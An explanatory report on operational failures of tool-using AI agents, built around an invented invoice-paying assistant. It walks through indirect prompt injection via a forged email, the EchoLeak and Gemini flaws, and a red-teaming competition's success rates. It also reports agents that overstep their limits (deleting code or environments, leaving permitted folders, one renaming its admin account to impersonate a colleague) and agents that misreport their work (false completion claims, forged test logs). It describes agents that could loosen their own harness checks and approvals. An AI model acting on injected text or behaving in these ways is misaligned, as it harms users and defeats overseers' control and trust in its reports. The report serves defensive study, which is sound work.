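# How tool-using AI systems fail in operation: prompt injection, guardrail bypass, lost context, bad fallbacks and supply-chain compromise

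## The parts of a tool-using AI system and the path of a request

A tool-using AI system, or AI agent, is a large language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, searching a database, running a program or paying a bill. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software has to supply the input, interpret the output, carry out any action the output names and handle errors. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that fix software faults from start to finish, operate live websites and run multi-step office procedures. How such systems fail depends heavily on how their parts fit together, so this report describes the parts first.

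An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives their results and continues until the task ends. The *orchestration layer* is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its actions, enforces permissions and handles errors. Engineers usually say "harness", a slightly broader term that also covers configuration and stored instructions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the relation as agent = model + harness.

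The harness, the second term of that equation, can substantially affect performance. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the software around it changed. On one set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is roughly one task solved against six, and the comparison did not equalise computing budgets, so the sixfold ratio is uncertain. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled comparison on 169 tasks, in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can also affect safety. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task could be more than a hundred times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in a research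 set-up, though this is the developer's own figure for a single evaluation.

### An invoice assistant

As an example, an invented company's accounts department uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up purchase orders, keeps notes on past dealings with each supplier and can make payments of up to €5,000. An accounts clerk has to approve larger payments. The agent normally runs on one model, and the orchestration layer switches to a second model, from another provider, when the first is unavailable. The company's engineers are the *developer*, and the employee who types requests is the *user*.

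Gertler and his co-authors divide a harness into eight components, which the assistant would fill roughly as follows.

| Component | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | The order of work: find invoices, match them to orders, pay, report |
| Context and memory | The emails, order records and notes that reach the model |
| Tool and action interfaces | Mail reader, order lookup, note store, payment |
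| Operational knowledge | The company's written procedure for invoices |
| Sandboxing | The servers and files within the assistant's technical reach |
| Permission model | Payments up to €5,000 without asking, larger ones only with the clerk's approval |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | A comparison of invoice and order, and a log of every step |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Time limits, retries, saved progress |

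They based this scheme on evidence from coding agents and call its fit to other work a hypothesis. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, read the source code of five open-source coding agents and identified ten components with much the same content as that scheme. The five products differed most in their security layer, which limits damage, so two products that look alike to a buyer can differ in how well they limit it. On several operating systems, OpenAI's Codex isolates the commands it runs, while two of the others, OpenCode and the OpenHands command-line program, had no such isolation at run time.

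### One request, step by step

The user types, "Pay this week's invoices that match an order." Before the model receives this, the orchestration layer assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model gets for one step: instructions, conversation, tool descriptions and tool results. The context starts with a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the whole job. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds this prompt from six pieces: the agent's identity, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on tools, facts about the machine, behavioural rules and skills.

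In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that every item in the initial prompt has one of four roles. From highest to lowest priority, they are system, developer, user and assistant. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the item. For the invoice assistant, the payment rules would go near the top, followed by descriptions of the four tools and then the user's sentence.

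The model now produces either a final message or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a mail folder or a sum of money. The orchestration layer carries out the request. Here the first call is to read the inbox, so the orchestration layer fetches the emails, appends them to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. In Codex, the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. A supplier's email is now in the same text as the company's payment rules, a few paragraphs below them, and stays there for the steps that follow.

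After looking up the order, the model produces a call to pay €3,200 to the account named in the email. This call has to pass some checks first. Xu writes the step as a short formula. The model π draws a candidate action ã from a probability distribution that depends on the current observation o and the retrieved memory m:

ã ~ π(· | o, m),  â = Validate(ã)

Only the validated action â runs. The candidate comes from a random draw, so the same emails can lead to a different tool call on another run. Anything that passes validation takes effect, so validation has to catch the model's mistakes. Xu proposes matching the checks to the stakes, so that a read-only query can run with little scrutiny, while an irreversible action such as a payment needs further verification or a person's confirmation.

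A *guardrail* is a check, made by fixed rules or another model, that should block unsafe inputs, outputs or actions. One guardrail in the assistant might compare the amount with the order, and another might use a small model to look for signs of fraud. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for an agent-building kit, describes both kinds. Developers can attach *hooks*, pieces of their own code that run outside the model's context and can stop a call before it executes, or they can let a classifier model approve and deny calls. Permission rules also determine which tool calls run automatically, which need approval and which never run.

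A *sandbox* is a technical boundary around what the agent's code can reach, whereas permissions define what the agent is authorized to do. As Gertler and colleagues point out, a process can stay inside its sandbox and still destroy files there that it had no authority to touch. A cautious approval policy, in turn, cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. A sandbox that lets the invoice assistant reach the bank's server does not protect against a wrong account number. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. Codex's sandbox applies only to the tool that runs typed commands on the user's machine, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

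Sometimes a check cannot finish, for example because the fraud model is down. A system *fails open* if it then lets the action through and *fails closed* if it blocks the action. Anthropic's kit fails closed in its default mode. It denies a call that needs approval if the developer has supplied no way to ask for it.

An *approval step* is a point where the system stops and asks a person to allow an action. The €3,200 payment is under the limit, so the system does not notify the clerk. If the payment were €6,000, the orchestration layer would pause and show it to the clerk for approval. The system's designers choose how much of the supporting evidence the clerk sees on that screen.

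The tool then runs with the company's banking credentials. The bank receives a valid order from an authorised customer, whether the account number came from the company's records or from a stranger's email. Security engineers call a component a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf.

The bank's confirmation goes into the context as a tool result, and the loop repeats with the next invoice. If a rule had blocked the payment, the refusal would have entered the context in the same way. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a blocked call does not necessarily end the task. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call. Developers can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but Anthropic's kit sets neither cap by default.

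### Tools, skills, memory and recovery

The assistant's order lookup and payment tool come from outside vendors through the Model Context Protocol (*MCP*), a common standard for connecting agents to outside servers. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a server can supply tools for the model to call, data for it to read and ready-made prompts. The standard is widely used, and the July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits. That release also lets a server interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation, so an approval step can come from the tool as well as from the orchestration layer.

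*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that protocols standardise how an agent invokes a tool, but not when it should do so or under what policy. Tool authors can label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. However, a March post from the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes every such label as a hint that the receiving software must distrust unless it trusts the server. Bolin notes that the list of tools can also change during a conversation.

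A *skill* is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. The invoice assistant might have one for reconciling foreign-currency invoices. In Anthropic's kit, a short description of each skill enters the context at the start of a session, and the full text follows only when the agent uses the skill. The model reads these instructions but may not always follow them, so a rule that must hold every time needs a hook or some other control outside the model.

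*Stored memory* is text that the orchestration layer saves between sessions and later adds to the context. The assistant might have noted in March that a supplier had changed banks. If the supplier has since changed back, the note can mislead the model even though the company's procedure is correct.

Every model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and long tasks reach this limit. *Compaction* replaces older context with a summary so that work can continue, but the summary may leave out particular instructions from early on. The *Agents' Last Exam* harness measures the context after each tool result and triggers compaction once the length passes a threshold. All five agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied use some form of compaction.

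A *fallback* is what the system does when its first choice fails, such as retrying, changing tool or switching to another model. If a payment tool times out, the timeout doesn't show whether the money left the account, so retrying could send it twice. MCP has a label for tools that are safe to repeat, and by default it assumes that a repeat is unsafe. Switching models can also cause problems, because the second model inherits rules and tool descriptions that the developers may have tested only with the first.

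### Who wrote the text, and who may give orders

By the time the assistant pays an invoice, its context contains text written by many authors. The company would want those authors to have the following levels of authority.

| Text in the context | Author | May it give orders? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and payment rules | Developer | Yes |
| "Pay this week's invoices..." | User | Yes, within the developer's rules |
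| Email and attached invoice | Supplier, or anyone who can send email | No; it makes claims that need checking |
| Purchase order | The company's buyers | No; it is a record |
| Tool description | Tool author | Only on how to call that tool |
| Tool result or error message | The tool's software, often quoting others | No |
| Skill | Skill author | Only on the task for which the developer installed it |
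| Note from an earlier session | The model, drawing on any of the above | No |
| Summary after compaction | Usually a model, drawing on any of the above | No more than the texts it replaced |

Nothing in the context itself enforces the last column. Role labels convey priority but do not closely track authorship. In Anthropic's kit, for example, the same type of message carries both what a person types during a run and what a tool returns. The last two rows are the difficult ones because a supplier's claim that passes through a note or a summary comes out in the assistant's own wording. Unless the software recorded where the claim came from, a later step cannot distinguish it from a company decision.

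### Operational failure

*Operational failure* is harm that comes from how the parts of a system work together in use, whether or not anyone attacks it. If the model misreads an invoice, the mistake is just a model error when the user notices it on the screen, but it becomes an operational failure when the misread sum passes a guardrail that checks only the €5,000 limit and the money leaves the account. A forged invoice could cause the same loss by the same route.

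Testing the parts one at a time can miss such faults. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as much text. Every concrete case of worsened quality that the researchers traced had passed all of the project's automated checks. The study measured success and cost rather than harm, but harmful changes can be missed in the same way. Gertler and colleagues describe a more worrying sequence, in which an agent that can edit its own harness loosens a test, then gives a new tool write access, then switches off the approval that governed the tool. Reviewing any one of these changes alone might not reveal the full loss of control.

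The main types of operational failure are these:

- *Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction; it is *indirect* when it arrives through content the agent reads, such as a supplier's email.
- Guardrails fail when they let a harmful action pass or block a legitimate one.
- Permissions and approvals fail when the agent uses authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, or when a person approves an action without understanding it.
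- Context and memory fail when a rule or fact that a later step needs has dropped out, or when an old or false one remains.
- Fallbacks and hand-offs fail when a retry repeats a payment, or when a second model or agent carries on without a restriction that bound the first.
- Supply-chain compromise occurs when a tool, skill, software package or model from outside arrives altered, or changes after the developer has checked it.

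For failures that involve an attacker, researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on who was attacking and how hard they tried. A defence that stops every attack on a fixed list of known attacks may still fail against an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker adjusts to that particular defence.

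## How these failures differ from the failures of ordinary programs

A programmer could write a script to process the same invoices without a language model. The script would take each invoice from a form with fixed fields, find the order by its number, compare the amounts, look up the supplier's account in the company's own table and send the payment. It would reject anything that did not fit the form. A company would want an agent for the invoices that the script rejects, such as one typed into the body of an email or one missing a digit from its order number, but the flexibility to handle them also changes how the system fails.

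### One channel for instructions and data

The script would probably keep its orders in a database that takes commands in SQL, a query language. In many early web applications, programmers built each command by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could get the database to run them. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The program sends the command with gaps in it and sends the values separately. The database treats whatever arrives in a gap as a value, even if it looks like a command.

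David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have such a remedy. A model reads its context as a single sequence of *tokens*, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next one, regardless of who wrote the text. In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give instructions priority over data, or scan for suspicious text. According to David C, all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

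He suggests thinking of the model instead as an "inherently confusable" confused deputy. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whom it is acting for. He sees no equivalent repair for a model, so designers have to accept some risk and use fixed, non-AI safeguards to limit what a confused model can do. If the system can't tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

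David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the invoice assistant, that means payments of up to €5,000 each to any account, even if the system prompt firmly forbids them. He also cites a rule of thumb from two developers that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party has. If this rule were applied strictly, the assistant could make no payments after opening a supplier's email, so another component would have to make them.

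David C's argument is a forecast based on how current models work, not a proof, and he words it as a possibility ("may never"). Better training can make attacks succeed less often, but unlike a parameterised query, which protects against every possible input, it leaves some inputs that work, and attackers can search for them.

The parameterised query stops an account number from acting as a command, but it doesn't make the account number correct. A forger could cheat the script too if it took account numbers from the form, but only by changing values in the fields the programmer had provided. A sentence in an email, by contrast, might set off any tool the assistant has.

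### Rules that hold with some probability

The script's spending limit is a line of code that works the same way every time. The assistant's €5,000 limit is just as firm because the orchestration layer enforces it. Other company rules, such as holding any invoice that disputes an earlier one, exist only as sentences in the prompt, and the model may not follow them in every run.

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each step goes right with probability *p* and the task needs *n* steps, the whole task goes right with probability *pⁿ*. For 50 steps at 99% this gives

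0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would finish only about three in five such tasks. At 99.9% per step the figure rises to 95%. To finish 99% of 50-step tasks, the agent would need about 99.98% per step.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that the steps are independent (a failure at one doesn't change the odds at another) and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Real runs can violate all three assumptions, which can make the formula's result too high or too low.

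Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time, using data from METR, an organisation that times people on tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a person, an agent has a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of a given length has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. Ord offered this as a baseline but withdrew the hypothesis in 2026, concluding that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

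*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curve of success against task length cannot establish that the risk of failure per step falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% risk of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 5% risk. The average risk at the start is about 2.6% per step. After 50 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 0.5%, even though the risk didn't change within any task.

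Repeated runs of the same task can separate these explanations under certain assumptions. Zhao used this method on METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results suggested a rising risk, but in the newer release the results depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

*pⁿ* can also be too optimistic. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33%, but the model solved 22%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents that persist in an error once they have made it. That can't be the whole explanation, because failures that merely cluster in the same runs leave more runs free of error. The longer tasks must also have been harder, or the risk of error must have risen during the run. Across all ten models,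 the average fell from 76% on short tasks to 50% on long ones, a smaller drop than the formula predicts.

So *pⁿ* shows how demanding long tasks are, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

### Errors that do not stop the run

A script that can't find an order usually stops with an error message, and someone looks into it. An agent keeps going after the same error. That is often what the user wants, since a second attempt may find the order under a slightly different number. But the model can also produce a workaround that nobody would have authorised.

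Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A script with the same job would most likely have stopped when the name lookup failed.

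An agent can also claim to have done something it hasn't. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told a coding agent to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system no longer started. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reversed the change, but the change was still there.

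Ordinary programs can fail silently too. A script that reads the wrong column will pay the wrong sums without reporting an error. But its "payment sent" message appears because a particular line of code ran, while an agent's closing message is generated text like everything else it writes. If that text is false, other components may work from invented information with no error signal, as Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*. The company using the invoice assistant should therefore check the bank's records rather than the agent's summary.

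### The fault and the damage in different places

Suppose the assistant misreads an email in March and saves a note that a supplier has changed banks. In May it retrieves the note and requests a payment. The guardrail confirms that the amount matches the order, the payment tool works correctly, and the bank pays the wrong account. Someone who investigated only the payment tool would not find the cause, which was the misread email.

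Wang and colleagues tried to measure this distance in 95 failed runs of six systems of cooperating agents. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from their main collection, that fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, they acknowledged the problem but carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

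These figures need some caution because a language model did the annotation, and no person has yet checked how reliable its judgements are. In 59% of the 88 runs, its starting point fell within one step of the one human labellers had marked, though the model and the labellers were answering slightly different questions. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and succeed anyway.

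A text search of the raw records showed more firmly that in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the coordinating agent crashed. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, most often the web-browsing agent. Anyone who relied on those labels to improve the browsing agent would have been fixing the wrong component.

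### Why one passing test proves little

When a script pays the wrong sum, a programmer can rerun it on the same invoice, see the same error, correct the code and check that the error is gone. The same check is much weaker for an agent because its actions vary from run to run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a strong computer-use agent, given ten attempts at each task, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. On the roughly 42% of tasks that it solved in some runs but not others, a single rerun could have passed or failed with no change to the system.

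To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 passes in a row, or 299 for fewer than 1%. Both figures assume that the runs are independent. Zhao warns that runs launched together may share the same infrastructure and so tend to succeed or fail together, in which case even 299 passes are weaker evidence than they seem.

Running one invoice many times also shows little about how the agent will handle other invoices. Zhao reports that in METR's data, all runs of a task by a given model had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent can therefore be consistent on the invoice that caused the complaint and unreliable on the next one. Tests need varied inputs as well as repeated runs, and an attacker will look for inputs that the tests left out.

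Newer models have not obviously removed the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found only small overall gains in reliability over 24 months of model development. The gains were moderate on simulated customer service and barely visible on general assistant tasks. The paper doesn't cover models released since then.

### What went wrong in 547 reported cases

The study by Al Hasan and Biswas, written for the software engineering conference ASE 2026, is the most detailed evidence in this report of what happens when people use agents for their own work, which laboratory runs don't show. It covers coding agents and leaves out deliberate attacks.

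The researchers began with 19 coding systems and dropped six frameworks because their problem reports mostly concerned the tools and their use rather than the underlying models. From the remaining 13 they collected 16,586 "issues", the public problem reports that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which reduced the pool to 789. Three people then read these and discarded set-up errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no operational harm, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

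To classify them, the first author listed failure types from 185 research papers and refined the list using 118 of the issues. Two more annotators trained on 100 issues, then independently coded sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 on the first set and 1.00 on the second, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. These values are very high, but the sets were small, and agreement shows only that others could apply the scheme consistently. The three coded the remaining issues independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The final scheme has 33 failure types, and an issue can have more than one.

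| Type of failure | Issues | Share of the 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40% | Changed existing files after an order only to add code |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24% | Deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18% | Left its permitted folder and edited files elsewhere |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16% | Relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working system |
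| Unsupported claim of completion | 86 | 16% | Claimed to have reversed a change that was still in place |

Al Hasan and Biswas label the last type "deception" but stress that the word describes the output, not any intention behind it. A separate category of 53 issues covers forged evidence, such as a made-up test log.

They rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical. The 150 critical failures involved immediate and irreversible harm, while the 176 high ones were severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. Users reported damage to a working system in 411 cases, lost data in 170, a security breach in 101 and lost money in 48. One developer was billed $2,400 after an agent set up an expensive database for 35 megabytes of data.

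These numbers come from complaints, and people are more likely to complain about a deleted project than about a slightly wrong comment. Severe cases make up 60% of the complaints but probably a smaller share of all failures. The data also leaves out companies that deal with incidents internally.

The study also doesn't count how often people used the agents without trouble. Bug fixing and system set-up account for over 65% of the incidents, but people may use coding agents more for those jobs than for others. In places Al Hasan and Biswas write as if they had shown that risk rises with an agent's freedom to change things, but they correctly acknowledge in their section on limits that the data can't support comparisons of risk between tasks.

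The incidents also predate many of the models now in use. Reports of contextual forgetting peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to five in January 2026. Models with longer context windows may explain the drop, but users rarely said which version they were running.

Public reports seldom include a full record of the run, so it is also hard to tell whether the model or the software around it was at fault. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of 15 cases to the model and six to the surrounding software. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the model's true share could be anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths. They also dropped six frameworks before counting, which removed many software faults and so raised the model's share.

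### Are these old faults under new names?

A sceptical engineer could accept all this evidence and still argue that the failures are not new. An agent that can delete a production system has too many permissions. A payment tool that accepts any account number lacks validation. A retry that pays an invoice twice is a well-known error in distributed systems, where programs on different machines coordinate over an unreliable network. Engineers have known the remedies for decades, and on this view they should apply them instead of inventing a new field.

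Amazon argued that an outage in December 2025 could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that internal users of Amazon's own AI tools had triggered at least two outages. TechTarget quotes an anonymous source from that report, who said the coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that there had been one brief interruption, to a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that a user's misconfigured access controls had caused it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a more serious 15-hour outage in October, which Amazon had blamed on a bug in its automation software.

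Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this account, but the account is plausible and doesn't contradict the anonymous source. Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever tool was in use. They would probably also have prevented many of the 134 destructive operations and 100 authorization bypasses on GitHub. The answers that no Magentic-One agent produced also came from an old kind of fault, an error handler that covered up a crash.

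The comparison with "any developer tool" overlooks that an agent can issue the command to delete the environment on its own during an unrelated task. A script with the same excess permission would delete it only if someone had written that command or an intruder had got in. Each time an agent runs, there is another chance that it will do so. The same misconfiguration is therefore more dangerous with an agent, although a single incident isn't enough to tell how much more.

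Some of the failures also involve instructions that permissions can't express. One user in the GitHub study told the agent to keep the existing design of a data-collection component, but the agent rewrote it. The agent needed permission to edit those files to do its job, and no access rule can distinguish an edit that respects a design from one that doesn't.

Wang and colleagues suggest that classical problems take new forms in agents. Together with the NCSC's argument, this roughly separates the old failures from the new ones.

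| Problem | What engineers already knew | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Keep data separate from commands | The model has no built-in boundary between them |
| Excess privilege | Give each component only the access that its job needs | Nobody can list in advance every action that the model might choose |
| Repeated requests | Attach a key to each request so that the receiver can ignore duplicates | The model writes the request afresh, so a retry may not match the old key |
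| Damaged records | Check that stored data is intact | An intact note can still be false |
| Irreversible actions | Restoring a program's state does not bring back a payment | Very little, but agent frameworks often don't record which actions have already taken effect |

The established remedies still apply and would prevent much of the damage, but they are harder to apply to an agent. The script's programmer can give it exactly the permissions its few lines of code use. The invoice assistant is meant to handle cases nobody foresaw, so the company has to decide what it may do before knowing what those cases will require.

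## Prompt injection: how text that an agent reads becomes an action

An attacker could try to steal money through the invoice assistant by sending it an email, without breaking into the company's systems. The assistant opens email from strangers as part of its job, and whatever it opens becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next action. By writing some of that text, the attacker can sometimes change what the assistant does.

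### From an email to a payment

Suppose a forger sends the company an email that looks like a routine invoice from a real supplier. The forger has written part of the text for the agent rather than the accounts department, to redirect the supplier's next payment to the forger's account. The email can take effect only when the user asks the agent to pay the week's invoices and the orchestration layer adds the email to the context as a tool result.

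He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context before step *t* as

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁),

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's request, the *a*s are the actions so far and the *o*s are their results. The developer writes *s* and the user writes *u*, but outsiders can write parts of the results. Once the forged email is among them, the context is H′ₜ instead of Hₜ, and the model draws its next action from π(· | H′ₜ). Because the email stays there, it may have no effect on the first payment and still alter the third.

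In that context, the developer's system prompt might restrict payments to the account on file, while the forger's email gives reasons to use another. As the NCSC's David C argued, the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Both texts change the probabilities of the next tool calls. Training usually gives the developer's rule much more weight, so most attempts fail. An attempt succeeds when the model still produces a payment call with the forger's account number.

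From there, every other component can work as designed. The guardrail checks the amount against the order, and they match. The sum is below €5,000, so the clerk never sees the payment. The payment tool uses the company's credentials, and the bank pays. The assistant may then correctly report in its closing message that it has paid the invoice.

Some deceptive emails are ordinary fraud rather than injections. If the forger just claims that the supplier has changed banks and the assistant believes it, the company has suffered invoice fraud, which also works on people. An injection can also affect things unrelated to the invoice, such as the notes on other suppliers. The two overlap a good deal in practice. In this example, code that compares the account number with a record outsiders can't edit would stop both.

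### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The forged email is an indirect injection, whereas in a *direct* injection the attacker is the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions from the system or the developer. For example, an employee might try to get the invoice assistant to ignore its rule to hold disputed invoices.

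A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse, such as helping with a weapon. It usually comes from the user too, but it targets the model's own refusals rather than a particular company's rules.

Jailbreaks and indirect injections need different defences. As He and colleagues point out, a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, because the request itself is the problem. In an indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate. If an assistant paying invoices stops work at the first suspicious sentence, it keeps the money safe but leaves the invoices unpaid. It has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the data.

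A model can also resist prompt injection well but be poor at refusing malicious requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported injection test. But when tested as an agent without Anthropic's additional production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

### Where the text comes in and how the damage gets out

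Email is the obvious channel for attacking the invoice assistant, but any content an agent reads can carry an injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as well. An attacker often needs to control only a small part of the source, such as a customer review on a shop's page, an advertisement beside a booking form or a comment in a program. Text inside a picture can also reach agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Later sections cover two other channels, tool descriptions and stored notes.

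Most of the harm is either unauthorized action or data theft. Unauthorized action requires only a tool that changes something, such as the payment tool. For data theft, the agent must be able to read private data and have some way to send it out of the company. Even tools that aren't meant for sending messages can do this. The invoice assistant can't send email, but each payment carries a reference line that the recipient can read, and each order lookup sends search terms to an outside vendor's server.

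Researchers at the security company Aim Security found an indirect route of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. The flaw, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), allowed an outsider to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search component could place the email in the context next to confidential material. The model could then write some of that material into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software would contact the address automatically, delivering the data to the attacker.

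Each component in that chain treated the previous one's output as safe. The search component accepted email from any sender as relevant material, the model followed instructions in it, and the software that displayed the answer accepted an address the model had written. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025 and said it knew of no affected customers.

Google's Gemini products have had design flaws similar to EchoLeak. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) describes three that the security company Tenable found in a cloud assistant, a model that personalises search and a browsing tool. Google has since fixed them. Researchers found both EchoLeak and the Gemini flaws, so neither case shows how often criminals succeed. But Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported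 in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The most detailed public measurements come from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, organised with AI developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Employees of several companies with models in the test co-wrote the paper, but participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't favour one developer.

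Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an ordinary task. The participant could insert text in one place that a real attacker might control, such as the body of an email. The agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action without hinting at it to the user in its closing message. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The designers kept every harmful action close to the agent's current work. For example, an invoice assistant might be made to pay the wrong account.

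Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with ordinary tools were the easiest to hijack at 4.8%, followed by agents that operate a graphical interface at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound because the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, whereas a forger would have to guess how the invoice assistant works. But the rates are also lowered by excluding attacks that the assistant revealed in its closing message, and a company gains little from hearing about a payment after the money has gone. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on the closing message. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same arithmetic suggests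 harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

The successful attacks were spread unevenly across scenarios. The 0.5% that worked against Opus 4.5 came from 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

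Some attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 texts that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One group of 63 nearly identical texts covered 21 scenarios and nine models. This suggests a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions, rather than a separate defect in each product.

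A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to prompt injection. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates (r = −0.31), and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Kimi K2.

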